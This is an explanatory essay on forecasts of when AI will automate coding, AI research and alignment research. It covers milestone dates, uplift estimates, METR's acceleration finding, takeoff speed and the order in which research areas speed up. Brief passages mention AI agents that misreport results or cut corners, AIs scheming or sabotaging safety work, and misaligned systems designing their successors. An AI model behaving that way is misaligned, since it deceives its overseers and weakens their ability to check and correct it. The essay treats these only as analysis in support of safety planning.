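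AI was probably not yet a noticeable help to alignment research in November 2025, when even the most enthusiastic of Anthropic's alignment managers put the gain in labour at about a third. A year later, it probably is a noticeable help with experimental work at the companies with the best models. Agents there write almost all the code and can run many standard experiments, and they have become much more reliable since the spring. Nobody has timed alignment researchers with and without AI, so this judgement is based on estimates that tend to be too high and on evidence from other kinds of research.

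The field as a whole is less likely to have passed a 1.5-times speed-up. Conceptual work has sped up less, and many alignment researchers work at universities and nonprofits, few of which could afford the $2,400 worth of AI that OpenAI's median researcher was using each day in October.

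## Forecasts of automated coding, automated research and AGI

Forecasters try to work out when a leading AI company could do without its programmers, and then without its researchers. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project have made the most detailed attempts. They use four milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
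- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is the group's name for AGI by the top-expert standard.
- **Superintelligence.** An AI is much better than the best people at virtually all such tasks.

In August 2026, the three forecasters' median dates for AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By 10 November, all three expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027.

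### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The group's AI Futures Model treats AC as a level of effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with improvements in how companies train it. The model simulates when the leading company will reach any given level. The level needed for AC is harder to determine, and the group has three ways of estimating it.

The oldest method extends the trend in METR's measurements of time horizon until it reaches the length of task that the forecasters think an Automated Coder (AC) must manage. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the requirement for AC from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80% success rate. That judgement removes about 1.6 doublings, which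 makes his AC forecast about six months earlier.

Nobody knows the right requirement, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. The result also depends on which tasks one measures. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On a random sample of tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or about 17 months of progress at Kokotajlo's rate.

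The second method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters guess how much such a company would earn when it first built an Automated Coder, then use this trend to estimate the corresponding capability. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company uses to serve customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

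Those figures can rise without any company growing faster. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Todd sees a similar pattern in the real figures, with OpenAI growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic growing 10-fold. The forecasters expected Anthropic to slow down soon and assumed growth of 5- to 7-fold.

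The third method, which the group added in August 2026 and now trusts most, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Its main advantage is that an Automated Coder must, almost by definition, make coding many times faster, whereas nobody can say what time horizon or revenue an Automated Coder implies.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not very independent, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three and the same simulation turned each answer into a date. The forecasters acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

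### The uplift calculation

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes a simple version of the third method that anyone can check. It assumes that the gain from AI grows exponentially. This gain is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

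log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

At five months each, this takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

If today's uplift is only 1.04, the gain must grow from 0.04 to 19, a factor of 475. That takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months, which gives a date of spring 2030. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound because it is the smaller of the two results from METR's second trial, and that trial probably missed many of the tasks that AI speeds up most.

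| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Time to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the uplift at which AC usually arrives in the full AI Futures Model. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the requirement matters much less than the doubling time.

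The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, the median respondent in a group of heavy Claude Code users reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, a broader group reported about 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1 had therefore grown from 0.25 to about 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's previous trend, so the forecasters adjusted the estimate to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought the gain was growing more slowly.

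Staff who always overestimate by the same proportion would not distort this trend much, but staff who overestimate more as their agents get busier would distort it. If the first answer was right but the second should have been 2, the gain would have doubled only twice, and each doubling would have taken about 80% longer. The corrected doubling time would then rise from 3.5 months to a little over 6, and AC would move to late 2028.

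According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model have more recently told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If 12 were the true coding uplift in early November 2026, it would need less than one more doubling to reach 19, and AC would arrive around March 2027. But the staff were probably overestimating, because by Greenblatt's rough formula, labour that is 12 times as productive should make research nearly 4 times as fast, about twice the rate that METR found.

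The full model allows the doubling time to shorten as AI takes over more coding and speeds up its own improvement. This is partly why Kokotajlo's final estimate was earlier than May 2028.

### How the forecasters' dates moved

The August update gives each forecaster's estimates for AC. There is a 10% chance that it arrives by the first date, a 50% chance by the second and a 90% chance by the third:

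| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters agree much more about how soon AC could come than about how late. Kokotajlo and Halstead have the same early date, but their late dates are about 20 years apart. Lifland puts more weight on mistakes in the model that nobody has noticed. An earlier version of the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC. Lifland's instinct was to move this to 2030, and Lifland still thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

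These estimates have moved in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might progress from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates when the group began writing. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely year but had somewhat later medians. (A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today.) By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because agents had improved at coding faster than they expected, and in August they moved them a little earlier again.

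The group also compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By August, their estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not made this clear before, and some members had not been assuming it. The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption matters more now that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. If the companies did slow down, AC could arrive years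 later than forecast without proving these forecasts wrong.

### The November revision

The August dates lasted less than three months. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its measured figure was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to roughly

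1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its earlier level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work with the same figure of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

They therefore tried several new ways of dating SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
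| Extend the growth in staff's reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't count further speedup from AI doing more of the research, so they are conservative in that respect. The last method does count it, and gives the earliest date. It is also the hardest to trust, because at most about one in 25 simulated futures passed the test. When a model assigns such a low probability to what happened, its structure may be wrong, and the few futures that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no strong conclusion. Adding a second condition, that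 the acceleration was only 1.2 in May, gave a later date.

Each forecaster now expects SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In November they also wrote that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged progress to be behind it. The August comparison combined many kinds of prediction, while the November one covered only the speedup, using evidence from one company.

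That evidence supports shorter timelines, but it doesn't show how much shorter they should be. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. If 1.4 is right and AI is again responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI would have raised the rate of progress to only about 1.3 times its earlier level. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so that result would have been little surprise.

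With the public models alone, a single jump with Mythos could explain most of the change. The case for a sustained acceleration is stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot examine them. METR's researchers write that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thought the published version "is missing too much" to settle the matter. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

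Several other people shortened their forecasts at about the same time. Many of them were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

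### How long takeoff would last

A date for AC or SAR is a poor guide to how long people would then have before AI far exceeded them. In *AI 2027*, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how the dates would change if everything happened at 65% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after it was published. At 65% speed, takeoff would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029, and would last about 18 months. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to slow progress further, before counting the help that AI gives to its own development.

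The group has since made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model. Earlier versions let a company benefit from a better training method as soon as somebody discovered it. In practice, the company must first train a new model with the method, which takes time even if AI does all the research. Since August, the AI Futures Model has simulated these training runs.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Halstead suspects that real research has delays the simulation misses, and sets a minimum of six months between AC and AGI in a quarter of the simulated futures. Halstead also caps the gap at two, five or ten years in many of the others, because AI might speed up the design and production of chips, an effect the simulation leaves out. Lifland shortens takeoff for a similar reason. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are guesses about things nobody has observed.

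In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate how much AI progress would fit into a short period once AI had fully automated AI research, if companies had no more chips than before. They guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they become harder to find.

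More recently, Lifland and colleagues applied a simple model by Davidson to the November evidence. The model gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own software without more chips. If it can't, the same evidence is compatible with a much slower takeoff.

### OpenAI's target and the outside forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date falls between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for AC, but OpenAI's target is for a system that does research rather than one that only writes code. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI believes it is making strong progress.

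A company's target is not a forecast, and OpenAI may choose a date to motivate its staff or impress investors. It will also decide for itself whether the system qualifies, as it did with the research intern. It looks very unlikely to meet its earlier four-year target for aligning superintelligence. Still, a company's researchers know about models that outsiders haven't seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat these researchers' expectations as weak evidence, reasoning that if nobody at the AI companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

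Outside panels have expected much longer waits. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute polled both groups in April and May 2026, before METR's report.

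The institute has also asked about a threefold acceleration of AI research by 2029, a milestone much closer to the subject of METR's report. Experts gave it a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. Both figures now look low. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it is already well on the way to three times, with a couple of years left. But METR's estimate is for one company and for well-specified tasks, and a panel that cared about progress on messier work could still reasonably give a low number.

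Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, but success at problems with checkable proofs is weaker evidence of how soon AI could run a research programme in which nobody can easily tell whether an idea worked.

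Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in a debate on Patel's podcast, giving a median of 2040 for full automation. Yet Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Comparing only the medians would therefore overstate Erdil's disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

### Why the dates are so far apart

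The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ partly because they are for different milestones. AI could take over AI research while remaining worse than people at many other professional jobs, especially ones for which companies have little data. A milestone that covers every occupation is also not reached until AI masters the last one. Suppose there were 100 occupations and AI had a 99% chance of mastering each by a certain date. If the chances were independent, AI would have only about a 37% chance of mastering all 100 by then. Real occupations share many skills, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still make the date later.

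This can't explain the whole gap. An AI that could take over AI research would probably be good at speeding up its own progress in other occupations. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 and the panel's milestone in 2050 must therefore believe that something would delay that milestone for more than two decades after AI automated its own development.

Data might slow progress for a while. Lifland notes that the AI Futures Model assumes that training data improve in proportion to training methods. That may be true of coding, where a computer can produce new exercises and score the answers. It is less likely to be true of work where AI must learn from people or wait months to see whether a decision was good. Lifland thinks that allowing for this would make the model's forecast for AC somewhat later.

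Computing power may also become a bottleneck, since automated researchers still need chips to run experiments. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year. This finding is hard to assess because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

Forecasters also differ in how much they trust a trend to continue. Naam argues that influential forecasts rely on benchmarks with clear answers and ignore how AI performs in ordinary work. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam concludes that the gap between the benchmarks and the real world is widening. But Greenblatt doesn't see the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company tasks growing rapidly.

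Naam's data come from real work, which makes them very relevant, but they cover only four months, and a change in what researchers delegate could hide some of the agents' progress. The uplift method avoids part of the problem because it starts from how much AI helps people with their actual jobs. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which introduces a different source of error.

Experienced forecasters' estimates can also be less stable than their precision suggests. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, a reader who had done detailed forecasts first described their views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking their own numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both AC and AGI, and said their views were not very stable on reflection. The August and November updates suggest that professional forecasters' views are similarly unstable.

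### How much the forecasts cover alignment research

Almost none of these forecasts predicts when AI will speed up alignment research. AC concerns coding, and SAR concerns research that makes AI more capable. Much of the evidence for SAR's date comes from improvements in AI's research taste, which researchers mostly measure on problems with a score. Lifland raised the assumed rate of improvement in research taste because early results from a company called P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on such problems. Opus 5 did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, so a system could qualify as SAR and still be a poor judge of which alignment research is worth doing.

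OpenAI's target is the clearest exception. The company wants its automated researcher to be able to "further progress on deep learning and alignment". But it has set a single date for both, so it could announce success based on deep learning research alone.

Lifland and colleagues discuss alignment mainly as a reason to slow down. They think companies are not on track to align SAR, and that letting a misaligned SAR design its successors would be extremely dangerous. thezvi also expects that the results of automated research would probably become more misaligned with each development cycle. In both accounts, AI becomes able to take over capabilities research before people have good reason to trust it with alignment.

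Halstead raises the possibility that poor alignment could delay AC. Agents that misreport their results or cut corners are less useful to programmers, and if companies cannot correct this as quickly as they improve the agents' technical skills, coding uplift may grow more slowly. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to work on alignment before AC. But they might fix only the faults that annoy their programmers and leave the ones that nobody notices.

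The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask the panel about alignment separately. But alignment research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that met the panel's milestone would outperform at least nine in ten alignment researchers. The panel's median members should therefore expect an AI this good at alignment research by their dates of 2047 and 2050 at the latest, and they could expect it decades earlier without contradicting their forecasts.

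## Forecasts of which research speeds up first, and of the time left

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is the most detailed forecast of whether AI will speed up capabilities or alignment research first. Written after OpenAI announced its 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher, it ranks ten research areas by how soon AI will make each one go ten times as fast. It forecasts that most capabilities areas will reach that speed before any safety area does.

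The author describes two possible futures to show why the order matters. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but does the same for alignment research only in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as it ordinarily makes in 20, while alignment research would make only two years of progress if AI gave it no help. In the other, alignment research speeds up first, and researchers solve the main alignment problems before anyone urgently needs the answers. The forecast covers only the order, so the gap could be two years or two weeks.

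### How the ten areas compare

The author scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI should speed the area up sooner. The factors have different weights:

- **Feedback (2.5).** Can researchers easily tell whether they have made progress?
- **Compute (2.5).** Would more labour help, or is the area mainly short of chips?
- **Engineering (1.5).** Is the work mostly routine engineering, or does it need new insights?
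- **Task length (1.0).** Can researchers divide the work into short tasks?
- **Incentive (0.5).** Do AI companies want to automate this area?
- **Scheming (0.4).** Would a misaligned AI have little reason to sabotage the work?
- **Data (0.2).** Are there many papers and much code to train on?

The scores combine the author's own judgement, which counts for five-eighths, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. These are the results, with the scores on the two heaviest factors:

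| Area | Field | Feedback | Compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model) | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
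| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training methods | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that people can't easily check) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Pre-training is the only capabilities area that falls behind some safety areas, because it needs so many chips.

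Alignment theory comes last despite a perfect score on compute. Multiplying each of its scores by the weight, in the order listed above, gives

3.45 + 25.00 + 2.25 + 2.12 + 0.94 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 34.76

The weights add up to 8.6, so the weighted average is 34.76 / 8.6 = 4.04. Compute contributes 25 of the 34.76 points. This average is probably too high for alignment theory, because not needing chips can't make up for being unable to tell whether a theory is right. A geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very low scores, would be about 2.7.

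### What the result depends on

The author warns that the conclusion is sensitive to the weights, which is easy to check from the published scores. Capabilities areas score much better on feedback and safety areas much better on compute, but these differences nearly cancel out at the chosen weights. Most of the remaining lead for capabilities comes from engineering, scheming and incentive.

Raising the weight on compute from 2.5 to about 5.4, with everything else unchanged, makes the two averages equal, and any higher weight puts safety ahead. At 5.4, compute would account for nearly half of the total weight, up from 29%. A weight that high would be reasonable if a chip shortage were about to hold back capabilities research, but METR found no sign of this at Anthropic.

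Better feedback could also close the gap. The safety areas average 3.4 on feedback and the capabilities areas 7.5. If nothing else changed, the safety areas would need to average about 7.7, so researchers would have to find measures of safety at least as good as the measures of capability.

Scalable oversight ranks second from last, yet it includes the weak-supervision problem on which Wen and colleagues' agents did well. One success doesn't refute a forecast about a whole area, but it suggests that the areas are too broad, since each contains some problems with a score and others without.

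Some capabilities scores may also be too high. Efficiency ranks second, but OpenAI's agents had their lowest success rate on writing the software that runs trained models. A reader objected more generally that all five capabilities areas assume AGI will come from improving today's language models. Inventing the transformer, the design behind those models, took the kind of creativity that the author mostly associates with safety research. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if AGI needed another invention like that.

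The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. It is best read as one person's carefully stated reasons for expecting capabilities research to speed up first. Those reasons look fairly strong for the next few years, but a difference of 1.24 points on a scale like this could mean almost any length of time.

### Execution before judgement

Alignment research could also speed up unevenly within each area. Africa sorts the work by what a researcher has to do:

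| Kind of work | Example | Forecast from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Improving quickly, with no firm date |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | About twice as productive, with no dramatic change in 18 months |
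| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably last, and not within 18 months |

Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can specify it well and check the result easily, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and the task does not combine many fields. These conditions tend to occur together, so the work falls into fairly distinct kinds.

The forecast period for execution ends in March 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so almost full automation by March would require very rapid improvement. The comparison is a little unfair to Africa, though, because OpenAI's figures include requests that researchers had not specified clearly.

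If execution used to take 60% of the time and becomes instant, and everything else becomes twice as productive, the remaining 40% takes half as long and research goes five times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, the non-execution work must have taken no more than 20% of the original time. Africa thinks most of the team's research programmes are stuck on formalisation, which suggests that this work takes a larger share. On this forecast, noticeable help easily arrives by 2027, but large help probably does not.

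Another of Africa's predictions already looks wrong, because AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Africa thought that AI might automate well-specified mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental work, so human theorists would remain essential for longer. The progress is good news for alignment theory where researchers already know what they want to prove, but choosing what to prove is formalisation, which Africa expected to change slowly.

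Africa also names developments that could overturn the forecast. A quick way to derive testable predictions from a definition would turn some formalisation into ordinary technical work. An AI might also be able to replace research taste by searching through many possibilities. In that case the last two kinds of work could speed up suddenly, and their equivalents in capabilities research probably could too.

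### How much work fits into a few months

Even if AI becomes a major help to alignment researchers only late, they might still get a lot done quickly, because a company can run many copies of an AI, each working much faster than a person.

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate in 2023. Finnveden imagined a cautious group of AI developers with a lead of some months over its rivals. The group keeps up the pace until further progress would be too dangerous. It then stops work on capabilities and has its AI do nothing but alignment research until the rivals catch up. The estimate has three main assumptions:

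1. The AI can write about 20 million tokens per second on the chips that the group used to train it.
2. It takes 100 tokens to do what a human researcher does in one second.
3. Ten copies of the AI work together as one researcher, each writing 50 tokens per second. The ten of them do five seconds' worth of human work every second. They also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes them 15 times as fast as a person.

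Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. The number of researchers looks too low by a factor of nearly three, since each group of ten copies uses 500 tokens per second, and 20 million tokens per second would therefore support 40,000 groups. But the assumption about how many tokens replace a second of human work matters far more, and Finnveden admitted to more or less making it up. If the AI needed 1,000 tokens, each month of lead would yield only a tenth as much research.

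Ryan Greenblatt made a larger estimate in a 2025 discussion of *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI. Greenblatt imagined AIs that slightly surpass the top human experts in AI research, safety and philosophy, at a company that spends 20% of its resources on alignment. They might do the equivalent of 3 million years of human work per year, with each AI working at 50 times human speed. The alignment share is 600,000 years of work per year, so the number of AIs working on alignment at any one time would be

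600,000 / 50 = 12,000

Each would do 100 months of work in two calendar months. Greenblatt rounded this to about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts, or 25 years if the company had six months. The true numbers could be very different, but even a tenth as much work would be an enormous increase for a field as small as alignment.

People could check only a tiny part of the research. If 1,000 human researchers spent those two months only reviewing it, each hour of review would have to cover about 500 hours of research. The company would therefore have to trust the AIs' judgement on most questions, including how to align the next generation.

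Greenblatt's example assumes that the AIs are already aligned well enough to try hard at work nobody can check. A MIRI supporter in the discussion objected that this assumes much of what people are trying to achieve. Greenblatt thought it would be an important concession to say that the problem comes down to aligning AIs of roughly human ability, which would be much easier to study than superintelligence. But Greenblatt also estimated about a 40% chance that such AIs would be scheming if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

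### Progress before and after handing over the work

In a separate comment in late 2025, Greenblatt tried to work out whether alignment could keep up if a company spent only 5% of its resources on it. Greenblatt assumed that AI would make AI researchers about three times as productive in late 2028, that an AI would code better than any human in late 2029, and that AIs would be capable enough to take over all safety research in late 2030.

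Greenblatt guessed that safety research would go about 2.5 times as fast in the first of those two years and 4 times as fast in the second. That would add up to 6.5 years of progress at the ordinary pace before the company hands over the research. The gains would come mostly from faster engineering and experiments at first, and later from a wider range of work. Greenblatt's formula implies that labour must be about five times as productive to explain METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the first of the two years may already have begun.

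Greenblatt did not think this would be enough by default. Greenblatt estimated the chance of failing to hand over safely at around 70% if companies allocated safety work as expected, and around 25% if they allocated it ideally. Greenblatt later said that part of the 70% estimate was too pessimistic, but did not give a new total. The gap between the two estimates suggests that how a company uses its safety researchers could matter as much as when AI starts to help them.

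Greenblatt guessed that after a successful handover, at least 100,000 AIs would need about 20 years of work to find a method for aligning much more capable systems. At 40 times human speed, this would take six months. Greenblatt thought it more likely than not that capabilities would advance dangerously far in that time, but also that alignment research would speed up as the AIs improved. Overall, Greenblatt gave the AIs about an 80% chance of keeping up.

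A reader pointed out that Greenblatt had earlier used an example with 50 times as much work, in which a million AIs each worked for 100 years. Greenblatt replied that a factor of 50 was within the margin of error. This uncertainty weakens every calculation of this kind, because knowing how much research fits into six months is of limited use without at least a rough idea of how much alignment requires.

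### Work that has to happen in order

Large numbers of researchers also help less if each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them.

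If AGI is 26 years away in this model, there is just enough time to finish the alignment work. Anything that brings AGI two years closer leads to failure, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that research that advances both alignment and AGI is worthwhile as long as it advances alignment more.

Soares expects that researchers can do most studies of how existing models behave in parallel, but that finding the right concepts will be slow. Soares compares this to Einstein's development of general relativity, and suggests that a field may need a new generation of researchers, trained in a half-finished theory, before anyone can see what is wrong with it. *The Problem* likewise argues that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers.

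One participant in the discussion of Soares's model objected that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Both can be right, because a field may need slow conceptual work before it can use many engineers.

The model is a strong argument against relying on more people, but AI would also think faster. At 50 times human speed, an AI could do 25 years of pure thinking in six months. It also might not need to wait for a new generation of researchers, because the closest equivalent might be training a new AI on the latest theory, which would take months.

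Experiments could be a much bigger obstacle. If half of the 25 years goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, the work still takes

12.5 + 12.5 / 50 = 12.75 years

An AI that thinks 50 times as fast therefore makes this research only about twice as fast. Running more copies of the AI does not help, because in this example each experiment depends on the one before it.

*The Problem* makes the same point about technology in general, comparing it to a faster car that still gets stuck in traffic. But it adds that fast thinkers can often manage with fewer tests. Software companies test several designs a day because testing is cheap, while designers of space probes, who can't test that often, plan carefully instead. MIRI uses this argument to explain why a superintelligence would develop weapons quickly, and it applies equally to an AI honestly working on alignment. Many alignment experiments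 also run entirely on computers. A share as high as one half therefore seems pessimistic, though the share would rise if researchers had to train large models from scratch or watch them work for days.

### Giving safety researchers a head start

Since capabilities research seems likely to speed up first, several people have proposed ways to change the order. One proposal in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is for a company to use each new model only for safety research for a month before its capabilities researchers can use it.

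The benefit of the head start depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the old model makes both kinds of research twice as fast and the new one makes them 2.2 times as fast. In the month when only safety researchers have the new model, they make 2.2 months of ordinary progress while capabilities researchers make 2, a difference of about six days. The benefit would be much larger if the new model could suddenly do most of the research by itself, but that is also when the company would be most tempted to break the rule.

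The same author suggests that companies commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. OpenAI's 20% promise shows how easily such a commitment can fail when nobody outside the company can check it. Even if a company kept its commitment, the computing power would mainly add parallel work. If Greenblatt's imagined company devoted 5% to alignment instead of 20%, it would have about 3,000 AIs working on it instead of 12,000, but each would think just as fast. A larger share would help with Soares's 900 years of parallel work but do little to speed up a 25-year task whose steps have to be done in order.

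### Preparing before strong help arrives

Safety researchers can also prepare their own work for AI. They could write detailed project plans for agents to carry out later, publish notes on failed experiments for models to learn from, and reframe more safety problems so that solutions can be scored. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* recommends that, until AI makes AI research more than three times as fast, a developer should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including getting ready to draw useful safety research out of its models.

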